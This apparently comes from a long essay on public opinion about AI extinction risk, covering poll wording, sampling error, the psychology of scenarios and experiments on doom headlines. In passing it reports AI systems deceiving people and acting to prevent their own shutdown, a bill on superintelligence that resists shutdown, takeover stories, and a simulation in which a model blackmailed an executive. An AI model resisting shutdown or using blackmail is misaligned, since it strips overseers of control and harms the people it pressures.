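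Neither international survey measures opinion on superintelligence. Someone in Indonesia who is excited about AI products may never have heard the argument that AI could end humanity, or may have heard it and agree with it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of American and British surveys, found that both publics may lean toward concern, though the evidence was mixed, and cautioned against generalizing to other parts of the world.

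The most important gap in the polling is China, which has the second most advanced AI industry and whose government would have to consent to any international agreement to slow AI development. International surveys usually find Chinese respondents among the most enthusiastic about AI in the world. However, these surveys often rely on online panels, which in China include too many educated city dwellers, and respondents may hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes. The results may be roughly right about enthusiasm for AI products, but they are weak evidence on whether Chinese people would support limits on superintelligence.

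### What people want done

Polls about policy seem to contradict each other. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (October 2025) reported that 64% of Americans wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it is proven safe or never developed. The polling company Verasight found 67% in favor of a temporary pause. But when the AI Policy Institute gave likely voters the option of a ban on systems more powerful than today's, only 21% chose it.

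These proposals are more similar than they sound. The ban in the AI Policy Institute's question would have lasted only until research proved such systems safe, which many people would call a pause. The main difference is in the other answers respondents could choose.

| What respondents could choose instead of a halt | Pollster | Share for the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; they said whether they supported an "immediate pause" | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 64% |
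| No regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% |
| Slowing down, or one of two other options | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% |

Suppose Marta, the invented nurse who wants a pause, would most like strict safety rules, would accept a pause if she couldn't have them, and dislikes the idea of no rules at all. With these same preferences, she says yes to the Future of Life Institute's pause, picks the AI Policy Institute's ban over no regulation but standards over the same ban, and tells Quinnipiac that companies should slow down. Campaigners for and against a pause can therefore both count her as a supporter.

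The AI Policy Institute's third pairing fits this order of preference. Asked to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, 78% chose standards and 8% chose no regulation. Respondents preferred standards to the ban and the ban to doing nothing, and the margin was widest between standards and doing nothing. Support for a ban on local data centers also depended on the alternative. When the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative came with rules, support for an identically worded ban fell to 38%. Part of that drop may be due to the job protections included in the rules, such as worker retraining.

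The institute compared standards with a weak alternative. Its "no regulation" option, which few politicians defend, placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, while the option with standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control. More realistic alternatives did better but still lost. Voluntary government review got 22%, against 65% for required review, and company-led standards got 24%, against 62% for government-led standards.

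Other pollsters have used pairs of options that are even more lopsided. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23% wanted them to develop it quickly, even if that meant making mistakes. Mentioning mistakes makes the fast option unappealing. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News question that gave a better argument for speed, staying ahead of countries like China, but eight in ten voters still preferred a careful approach. Neither question seems to have offered an undecided option, since the answers add up to 100%. Rutgers gave a reason for each side, and 59% chose strict regulation because of AI's risks, 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation, and 16% chose neither. That is probably closer to the real balance of opinion on regulation than 78% to 8%.

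Mentioning a drawback doesn't always reduce support. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Agreement tends to be highest for proposals that don't specify who would carry them out. In 2025 Gallup found that 97% of Americans agreed AI safety should be subject to rules, but only 54% wanted the government to make rules for private companies. Almost as many, 53%, wanted companies to write a shared set. The 97% includes people who would let the industry regulate itself.

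Supporters of a halt usually want an international agreement, because a halt in the United States alone would leave Chinese laboratories free to continue. But a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 found them almost evenly split, with 51% for coordinating with other countries on AI and 49% for acting independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and six in ten Republicans favored acting independently. Many people who want AI to slow down have evidently not decided whether they support the treaty a slowdown might require.

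### When the sponsor has a cause

Like the Future of Life Institute, the AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group. It works to turn public concern into regulation, although it describes its research as independent. Demand Progress, which also paid for a poll, is a progressive campaign group. Their advocacy does not make their numbers false. Quinnipiac, which is not an advocacy group, found 86% support for safety standards, more than the AI Policy Institute found. But sponsors choose the questions and decide which answers to headline.

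Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) includes a leading question about whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", which then suggests biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or the blackmail of users as examples. Only 63% said yes, and the other 37% said no or were unsure. Since the statement is close to undeniable, this result is mostly evidence that many respondents had little idea what AI can do.

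In September 2026 Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of voters in a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, supported a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and would ban superintelligence. It defines superintelligent programs as ones that can both surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. Someone could support banning such programs without objecting to a superintelligent one that doesn't resist being shut down.

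The Future of Life Institute's poll is among the most detailed on superintelligence. Its 64% against superhuman AI combines 30% who said it should never be developed with about 34% who would allow it once scientists agree that it can be controlled, which is a very demanding condition. The institute emphasized that just 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but this is the share who wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette's figures imply that another 11% or so would let companies develop it through normal business processes, which describes the status quo at least as well.

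Respondents in the same poll were more permissive when they rated approaches one at a time. Heavy regulation, regulation like that for pharmaceuticals, and regulation like that for software had the most support, followed by an immediate pause. Since 73% supported heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause on development, at least 37% must have supported both. Among daily users of AI, 39% supported "unrestricted" development. People can support several incompatible policies when they rate each one separately, so these ratings show which policies they would accept rather than which one they want.

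Some respondents may have misread the question. Asked whether "potential extinction of humanity" was a good or bad reason *not* to develop superhuman AI, 66% called it a good reason and 23% called it a bad one. I think it's more likely that many of the 23% clicked "very bad" because they thought extinction would be very bad than that nearly a quarter of Americans consider it a poor argument against building something. Only about 14% called the leading benefits of superhuman AI, such as solving scientific problems, a bad reason to build it, and that question had no "not" in it. If this guess is right, the poll understates how many people accept the argument from extinction.

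In the poll, people who scored high on a test of what AI can already do were much more likely to call extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI (79%) than those who scored low (48%). But the test marked people correct for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who had followed the warnings about AI would have picked up those points, so the test partly measures exposure to those warnings. Low scorers were also less impressed by the benefits of AI. Of these, 68% called curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. Low scorers may just have had fewer opinions. People who rated *themselves* as experts tended to be more open to letting technology companies decide, which doesn't fit the idea that knowing more simply makes people more cautious.

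### What the margin of error leaves out

For a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual margin of error in percentage points is at most 98/√*n*. With the AI Policy Institute's 1,007 respondents, that gives 98/31.7, or about 3.1 points. The institute reports 4.2. Working backwards, a margin of 4.2 needs a simple random sample of

*n* = (98/4.2)² ≈ 545.

The 1,007 interviews have an effective sample size of 545, meaning they provide about as much information as a simple random sample of that size.

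The loss comes mainly from weighting. Suppose half of all voters are under 45, but only 200 of a poll's 1,000 respondents are. To restore the balance, the pollster counts each younger respondent as 2.5 people and each older one as 0.625. The results then depend heavily on those 200 people, and a few unusual respondents among them can shift the whole poll. The standard formula for effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which here gives 1,000²/1,562.5, or 640. The AI Policy Institute weighted its sample by sex, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

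A larger margin can therefore mean that a pollster is being more honest about its uncertainty. AP-NORC, which recruits its panel at random, reports a margin of 2.9 points for 2,140 people. This implies an effective sample of about 1,140, or 53% of its interviews, almost the same as the AI Policy Institute's 54%. Bryson Gillette also weighted its sample of 2,000, but it reports a margin of 2.2 points, which is the figure for 2,000 unweighted interviews. If weighting reduced its effective sample by the same proportion as in the other two polls, its margin would be about 3.0 points.

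The margin of error for a subgroup is even larger. The AI Policy Institute polled about 339 Republicans, and if weighting reduced their effective sample by the same proportion, their margin is around 7 points. With a similar number of Democrats, a gap between the parties of less than about 7 points on the "off switch" question could be chance. The institute describes partisan differences on its main safety proposals as negligible. The measured gap is small, at 5 points (88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans), but a real gap of 10 points would also be consistent with the data. The institute also states that among Republicans every oversight measure it tested "clears 65%", but its own figures show 61% support for government-led safety standards and 49% for coordination with allies.

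These calculations don't account for self-selection, because the margin of error covers only chance differences between samples. If people who join online panels differ from everyone else, every sample of them will be wrong in the same direction. If 70% of people who take web surveys favored a pause and 60% of everyone else did, a poll of a million panelists would report 70%, with a margin of a tenth of a point. If panelists were a twentieth of the population, the true figure would be 60.5%. Weighting helps only where the difference follows age, education or another trait the pollster weights by.

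Bryson Gillette writes that all its respondents were "randomly selected", but it interviewed them by text message and through a panel, and a random draw from a panel includes only people who joined it. The AI Policy Institute once had YouGov repeat some of its questions and got similar results. This is reassuring about the institute's polling supplier, but it can't reveal any bias that opt-in panels share, because YouGov's panel is also opt-in.

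A better test of whether self-selection inflates concern is to compare an opt-in poll with a random sample on nearly the same question. In June 2026, an opt-in poll by the AI Policy Institute found 56% of likely voters more concerned than excited about AI and 18% more excited. Less than two weeks later, Pew's randomly recruited panel found 52% more concerned and 9% more excited. The levels of concern were similar, but the opt-in sample had twice as many enthusiasts, perhaps because people who answer web surveys for money are comfortable with technology, or because more undecided people chose the middle answer in Pew's survey. On this evidence, self-selection does not explain the high level of concern in polls of Americans.

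## How a detailed story changes a probability judgement

Poll questions about extinction usually specify the outcome but not how it would happen. A scenario adds the events leading up to it, which makes the whole story less probable but often more believable. Most research on this mismatch isn't about AI, but it is relevant to how seriously to take someone's p(doom) after they have read a vivid account of extinction.

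### The bank teller and the diplomats

Two things can't both happen more often than one of them happens. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction rule and showed how readily people break it. They told 142 students about Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

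The students seem to have judged how well each description fitted Linda instead of how likely it was. When the researchers left out her personality and described her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable.

Adding a cause, like adding a fitting detail, can make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and had students rank several things he might have done by likelihood. Some lists included "killed one of his employees", and others added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. Students ranked the version with the motive higher, although it excludes killings for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defense. Stories of AI takeover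 also nearly always give the machines a motive.

The experiment closest to an AI scenario took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together, more than three times higher, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

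No forecaster contradicted themselves, because none saw both questions. The first group may not have thought of Poland, in which case the second group's estimate was better informed and the first group's was too low. The experiment doesn't show which estimate was closer to the truth, and Tversky and Kahneman allow that people may overestimate events that fit a good story, underestimate those that don't, or both. The same doubt applies when a scenario raises someone's p(doom) from 2% to 6%. The story may have misled them or reminded them of a real danger they had overlooked.

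Part of the effect comes from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Students given a minute to list seven-letter words ending in "ing" produced 6.4 on average, while students asked for seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter produced 2.9, even though every word of the first kind is also one of the second. When other students were asked how many such words they would expect in four pages of a novel, typical guesses were 13.4 for the first kind and 4.7 for the second. People who have just read a detailed story about an AI takeover can easily recall one example, and they have probably read no equally detailed story in which nothing much happens.

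People make this error less often when they are asked for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group. Someone reading a scenario could likewise imagine 100 possible futures and ask how many contain the whole story. This may help less, though, because possible futures are harder to picture as a group than men are.

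Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke mistakes, so the results don't show how often people make them in ordinary life. But a published scenario doesn't come with a shorter version beside it, and that comparison helps people avoid the mistake. Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Burdensome Details*, where he called correcting oneself in a direct comparison a "band-aid" and suggested that futurists might be producing "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories". His criticism also applies to stories that support his own side.

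### One path and many paths

Suppose a takeover story has ten steps, and each is 90% likely if the previous ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or about 35%. With steps that are 95% likely, it is 60%, and with steps that are 80% likely, it is 11%. For the whole story to be 90% likely, each step would have to be about 99% likely.

Readers easily miss this because, as Tversky and Kahneman noted, people more naturally ask how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. At each step of the takeover story, a reader can ask whether it would follow from the last and reasonably answer "very probably". After ten such answers, the ending may feel about 90% likely too.

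The 35% is the probability of one exact story, however, and the same ending may be reachable in other ways. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe by five different paths, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between automated armies. If each has a 4% chance and no two can happen together, the probability of catastrophe is 20%. A critic then proves that one path is impossible. Of the original 100 points of probability, 96 remain, and 16 of those belong to the other four paths, so the probability of catastrophe is now

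16 / 96 ≈ 17%.

The critic has completely refuted a story but removed only a sixth of the risk. A writer who makes one path convincing should have a similarly small effect. If the writer raises a reader's estimate for that path from 4% to 8%, and the reader's other estimates stay the same, the total rises from 20% to 24%.

A refutation matters much more when it removes an assumption that several paths to the same outcome share. The philosopher Blay Whitby's complaint that nobody had explained why robots should want power applied to every story of a robot uprising. Showing that a particular factory couldn't build robots fast enough would undermine only one such story.

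Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps can also make a risk look too small. Almost any outcome looks improbable once a critic divides it into enough steps, particularly if they estimate each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. If the first nine steps of a takeover story came true, AI would have turned out to be about as dangerous as the author feared, and the tenth step would probably be more likely than it looks today. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. That is a sound reason to doubt a particular story, but a weaker reason to doubt its ending, which might not require all of those steps.

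Tversky and Kahneman also warned that thinking in scenarios leads people to judge an outcome reached through a chain of likely steps as more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. Their example was a careful plan, whose success makes a coherent story even though many small mishaps could make it fail. People may therefore overestimate the chance that an AI takes over by carrying out a brilliant plan, and also the chance that a company's plan to control its AI works.

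### Totals above 100%

Describing an event in more detail can raise its judged probability, even if the event is still the same. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" is the same event as "death from an accident", but the longer description tends to get a higher estimate. Psychologists call describing an event this way "unpacking" it. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) reported this effect and also found that unpacking the alternative lowers the event's judged probability.

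Without presenting any evidence, a writer can therefore raise a reader's p(doom) by listing six ways AI could kill everyone, or lower it by listing six ways humanity could survive. This may partly explain why AI researchers in 2023 gave catastrophe a lower mean probability when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they were asked only about extinction or disempowerment. The five-outcome question unpacked the alternatives to catastrophe. The two questions also described the catastrophe differently, so unpacking may not account for the whole difference.

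The effect is not universal. Support theory predicts that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite will add up to 100%. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the total was sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

Before his work on superforecasters, Philip Tetlock tested how working through scenarios affects experts' probability judgements. Consultants often recommend such exercises as a cure for overconfidence because they make people consider futures they would otherwise ignore. According to the economics website Econlib (2006), which cites Tetlock's book on political experts, he asked participants to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should.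 Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%.

The participants became less accurate as well as less consistent, because they raised their estimates for things that never happened. The effect was strongest when "foxes", Tetlock's term for thinkers who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory, judged topics in their own specialty. Foxes normally forecast better than the more dogmatic "hedgehogs", but in this exercise their openness made every imagined future seem plausible to them, while hedgehogs dismissed the odd ones. This is a reason to doubt that open-minded AI specialists will be good judges of AI scenarios.

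Dividing every answer by 1.58 brings a total of 158% down to 100% and turns a 20% estimate into about 13%. But this requires a list that covers every possible outcome, with no two that could both happen. Researchers who ask only for p(doom) can't tell whether the same person would also give a 70% chance to a wonderful future and 60% to an ordinary one.

Using a single scenario instead of several creates a different problem from inflated totals. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners who rely on a single scenario are more likely to anchor on it, meaning that they base all later estimates on their first one. A government that started from one famous story about AI might spend years adjusting the story's date without ever asking whether a different danger was more likely.

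### A risk that feels close

A story can also change how readers feel about a danger without changing how likely they think it is. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write about their own lives in an imagined future, with an AI system suggesting how each passage might continue. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the writers imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In another, with 894 participants, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily lives. Other participants read a prepared story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

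Writing a personal story made both risks feel closer than reading a prepared one did. The difference was a little under 0.4 standard deviations for each risk, so the average writer felt closer to the risk than roughly 64% of readers did. The effect on policy opinions was much less consistent. Compared with readers, people who wrote about the cyberattack became clearly more supportive of protecting satellites (0.54 standard deviations). People who wrote about the medical delay became only slightly more supportive of science funding (0.16), and they did not clearly differ from people who wrote about something unrelated.

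The two experiments used different questions about policy, so the difference in their results may not come from the topics alone. In the science experiment, however, the effect on opinions was mostly among people who knew little about the subject. Most people know little about superintelligence, so a personal story about it could change their opinions more than it would change an AI researcher's. A stronger feeling does not necessarily mean a higher p(doom), because someone can vividly imagine losing their phone signal to a satellite attack without thinking the attack is more likely than before.

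### Mistakes in the other direction

A danger's resemblance to a film is not a reason to dismiss it, though someone who knows about these effects may be tempted to. In a 2007 essay on generalizing from fictional evidence, Yudkowsky complained that people responded to the subject of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if the films were past cases to learn from. Screenwriters choose events because they are exciting, so a film in which machines attack people is not evidence for or against that happening. Comparing a warning to *The Terminator* may identify where the idea came from, but the idea still has to be judged on other grounds.

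In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom described a related problem that he called the good-story bias. If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overrate futures that make good stories. He pointed out that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct, because that would be no fun to watch. By this reasoning, people may be overrating the chance of a long war between humans and robots, with heroes on the human side, and underrating the chance of a quick or dull catastrophe. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt the plots of many AI stories, but not a reason for a low p(doom).

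Some academics think dramatic stories about AI crowd out other subjects. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 and found them tired of stories that present AI as either a menace or a miracle cure. They wanted more stories about everyday uses and about what people hope for from AI. The interviews recorded what these scholars believed about the public but did not test whether dramatic stories misled anyone.

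The objection that such warnings resemble science fiction may be getting weaker. In a discussion with readers on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, a member of the group said that critics had called these worries science fiction for decades. He argued that this is getting harder to say seriously now that the largest technology companies say they will build superintelligence and the most-cited AI scientists say it could kill everyone. Those statements don't establish how large the danger is, but they are better evidence about it than a scenario's resemblance to a film.

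Another mistake is failing to imagine fast growth. Suppose some ability of AI systems doubles every six months, so that it grows from 1 to 4 in the first year. Someone who expects the same gain of 3 every year will predict 7 after two years. The actual figure will be 16, but the gap is easy to put down to a temporary spurt. After five years, the prediction will be 16 and the actual figure 1,024. A story that shows the fifth year in detail may seem absurd to this person, even though it follows from an ordinary trend. But the trend may also stop, and a story based on it hides the assumption that it will continue.

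Scenarios persuaded Tetlock's experts on Canada that too many dramatic things might happen, while most recent forecasters of AI expected too little of it. An exercise that raises the judged probability of change would presumably have improved many AI forecasts, but it would have worsened forecasts about carbon capture, which were already too optimistic. Scenarios seem to push estimates toward change whether or not change is coming, so they can't be relied on to correct a bias unless someone already knows its direction.

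### What scenarios are good for

Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could help forecasters by stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and helping to set limits on its probability. They objected to using scenarios as the main tool for estimating that probability. The best arguments for scenarios likewise don't require the reader to think the story is likely.

One such argument is that writing a story forces the writer to be specific. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing any plan for advanced AI by trying to write a plausible story in which it works. Someone writing a story about "Beat China to AGI", for example, would have to decide how America uses its lead once it has won and China is a year behind and racing to catch up, which the slogan doesn't specify.

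The group reports that it found a gap in its own work while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. The two countries would need ways to check on each other, and much of the necessary technology did not exist. The group added a crash program earlier in the story to develop it, and changed its real policy priorities as a result. It might not have noticed the problem if it had only called for a treaty in the abstract.

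The AI Futures Project considers this a minimum standard, like asking a construction firm for a blueprint before considering its bid. It also concedes several of the psychologists' points. Writers may grow more confident while still skipping the parts they don't understand, and phrases like "with 38% probability" are awkward in a narrative. The group calls anchoring on one story perhaps the biggest risk, and recommends writing several. Its evidence that the method works is mostly its own experience. A skilled writer could also make a bad plan succeed on paper by having everyone in the story cooperate at the right moment. The group's answer is to check whether each actor is following its own incentives, though one reader objected that this assumes rational governments.

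Officials who use scenarios usually write several. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, describes five contrasting futures that combine six major uncertainties in different ways. The scenarios leave out any new British government policies, so officials can add a policy to each and see where it fails. GO-Science states that the five are not mutually exclusive and that the future will contain elements of each, so asking for five probabilities that add up to 100% would be meaningless. A policy that works in all five scenarios may be worth having even if none of them comes true.

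The other main argument for scenarios is that they widen the range of things people consider. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, tested this with 45 people, who filled in a form on the possible benefits and harms of an AI health product. One group went straight to the form. A second group first read short AI-written stories in which such products helped or hurt someone. A third group also discussed the stories with AI characters playing experts.

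In the group without stories, three of 17 types of harm made up 79.1% of the answers: worse health, loss of a service or benefit, and invasion of privacy. The other groups' answers were more varied. The researchers measured this variety with Shannon entropy, which can be converted into an equivalent number of equally common categories. That number was about 5 without stories, about 8 after reading them, and 13 after reading and discussing them. Some harms, including cultural and political ones, came up only in the discussion group. Stories also widened the range of benefits people named.

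This is encouraging but limited evidence. The sample was small, most participants had technical backgrounds, and the two people who categorised the answers agreed only moderately well. Some participants may have repeated harms from the stories, and the group with the best results also had a discussion, which might have helped even without a story. The study also counted the kinds of harm people could name but didn't measure how likely they thought each one was. Tetlock's experts could also name more ways for Canada to break up after their exercise, but their probability judgements got worse.

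## Experiments on people who read or hear a warning

The studies of Linda and of suspended diplomatic relations were about stories in general. Since 2022, researchers have also tested warnings about AI directly, by asking people for their opinions after they read or hear one. The largest of these tests, with 10,800 participants, came from a debate about whether warnings of extinction are themselves harmful.

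### The distraction hypothesis

In June 2023, shortly after hundreds of scientists and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that talk of extinction encourages investment in AI, weakens the case for regulating the industry, and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. They and other critics that year claimed that such talk draws attention away from harms AI does now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. This claim is known as the distraction hypothesis.

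In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) replied that the editors had overlooked a basic rule of safety. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while the agency's own engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is 38,000 times higher, although the comparison is loose because a flight lasts a few hours and the estimate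 covers most of a century.

Price's rule is a good answer to people who say extinction is too unlikely to discuss. But the distraction hypothesis is about where the time for that discussion comes from, which the rule doesn't address. Someone could accept the rule and still believe that each hour a parliament spends on superintelligence takes an hour away from facial recognition. Price says that good regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, and that neglecting either would be like working with one hand tied. This is sensible advice, though parliaments may not follow it.

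In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. They listed four effects that critics attribute to such talk: more hype and investment, more influence for executives, companies steering public discussion toward the future, and politicians writing laws for machines that don't exist yet. For each, they asked whether it had happened, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

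The evidence did not support most of the claims. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one on catastrophic risks. Searches for topics in AI ethics had held steady or grown, and organizations in that field were still receiving grants. Swoboda and colleagues do allow for some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data might do a lot for fairness but very little to prevent an AI takeover.

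One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. The larger problem is that attention to present harms can grow and still grow more slowly than it would have without the talk of extinction, and nobody can observe a 2023 in which the statement never appeared. An experiment can make this comparison, at least for individuals, by showing the warnings to some people and not to others.

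### What the headlines changed

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run between February and June 2024. The participants were Americans and, in the second experiment, also Britons, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take studies for pay. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times*, so that style differences between newspapers would not affect the results.

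Afterwards, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. They calculated a *p*-value for each, which is low when chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the one observed. Even if none of the hypotheses were true, testing each at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives, so they also calculated *p*-values adjusted for the number of tests.

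| Rating, compared with people who read nothing | Experiment and scale | Effect of doom headlines | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
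| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the distraction hypothesis were right, the numbers in the last seven rows would be negative. Six of the seven are positive, although most are too small to distinguish from zero. If anything, people who read about extinction thought AI was slightly more capable of ordinary harm too, perhaps because the headlines made AI seem more powerful in general.

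The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. The larger June experiment did not reproduce this drop. Its published *p*-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3, which makes the June result hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42 but compatible with one of 0.15. A small distraction effect on this measure therefore remains possible.

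Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms and even of AI's benefits, which makes the impact ratings harder to interpret. Few people can really believe that human extinction would matter only as much as job losses. Some may have given job losses a 9 or 10, leaving no room on the scale for anything worse. Others may have lowered their score for extinction because they thought it wouldn't happen, although they were asked to suppose it had.

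The effect on beliefs about catastrophe is clearer but modest. A rise of a quarter of a point is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step and nobody else moving. On the ten-point scale, the rise covers about half as much of the scale and is not statistically significant after the adjustment. It also concerns what AI is capable of causing. The original question asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each problem, and Hoes and Gilardi later separated the parts because they realized that the wording mixed different judgments. A reader could easily come to believe that AI is capable of ending humanity without thinking it any more likely to do so, and Hoes and Gilardi's article does not report an estimate of whether the headlines changed how likely people thought a catastrophe was within ten years.

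### Attention outside the survey

Hoes and Gilardi show that reading about extinction doesn't consistently make people less worried about bias or misinformation. But the critics' main complaint was about limited resources, such as who gets grants, which experts ministers invite, and what a legislature has time to pass. A survey participant can give every danger a 10, while a foundation has to divide its money between causes and a newspaper has only one front page. A government could therefore move its AI staff from bias and misinformation to extinction risk even if the public remained just as worried about bias and misinformation.

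Rankings would test the distraction hypothesis better, because one item can rise only if another falls. Hoes and Gilardi had participants rank outcomes in the first two experiments, but their published test of the hypothesis uses the ratings. An imaginary budget, like the $10,000 that the Forecasting Research Institute had its tournament participants divide, would force the same choice. Either method would still measure the priorities of individuals, not those of institutions, which depend on lobbying, elections and the subject of the last summit. Swoboda and colleagues concede that Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasized existential risk. They consider this natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit concentrates on global warming rather than habitat loss.

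The experiment also lasted minutes, while the critics were worried about years of coverage. If each wave of alarming news displaced a little reporting on other harms, people would hear less about those harms and might eventually care less about them. Showing five headlines to people who already know about deepfakes can't reproduce that gradual effect. The experiments are therefore good evidence against distraction in individual readers, but they provide little evidence about distraction in funding or political agendas. Swoboda and colleagues found little sign of distraction in those areas but could not rule it out.

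### Longer readings for people new to the subject

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people seven or eight pages to read, a stronger exposure than a headline. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* mainly studied whether humanlike wording, such as "how they think" in place of "the mechanisms behind them", changes what readers believe about AI. Four of the five packets were neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, with a humanlike and a plain version for each topic. The researchers included a fifth packet, "Doomsday", to check that reading could change opinions at all within one session.

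The Doomsday packet contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's report on a simulation in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive. Hou and colleagues excluded people who had a computer science degree or had taken a course on AI. Participants answered questions before and after reading, and those who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right were dropped. That left 815 people, 97 of whom had read the Doomsday packet.

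Humanlike wording made almost no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The Doomsday packet did change some opinions. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times more probable the results are if opinions changed than if they didn't, and they treat anything above 10 as strong. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for faith in safety testing.

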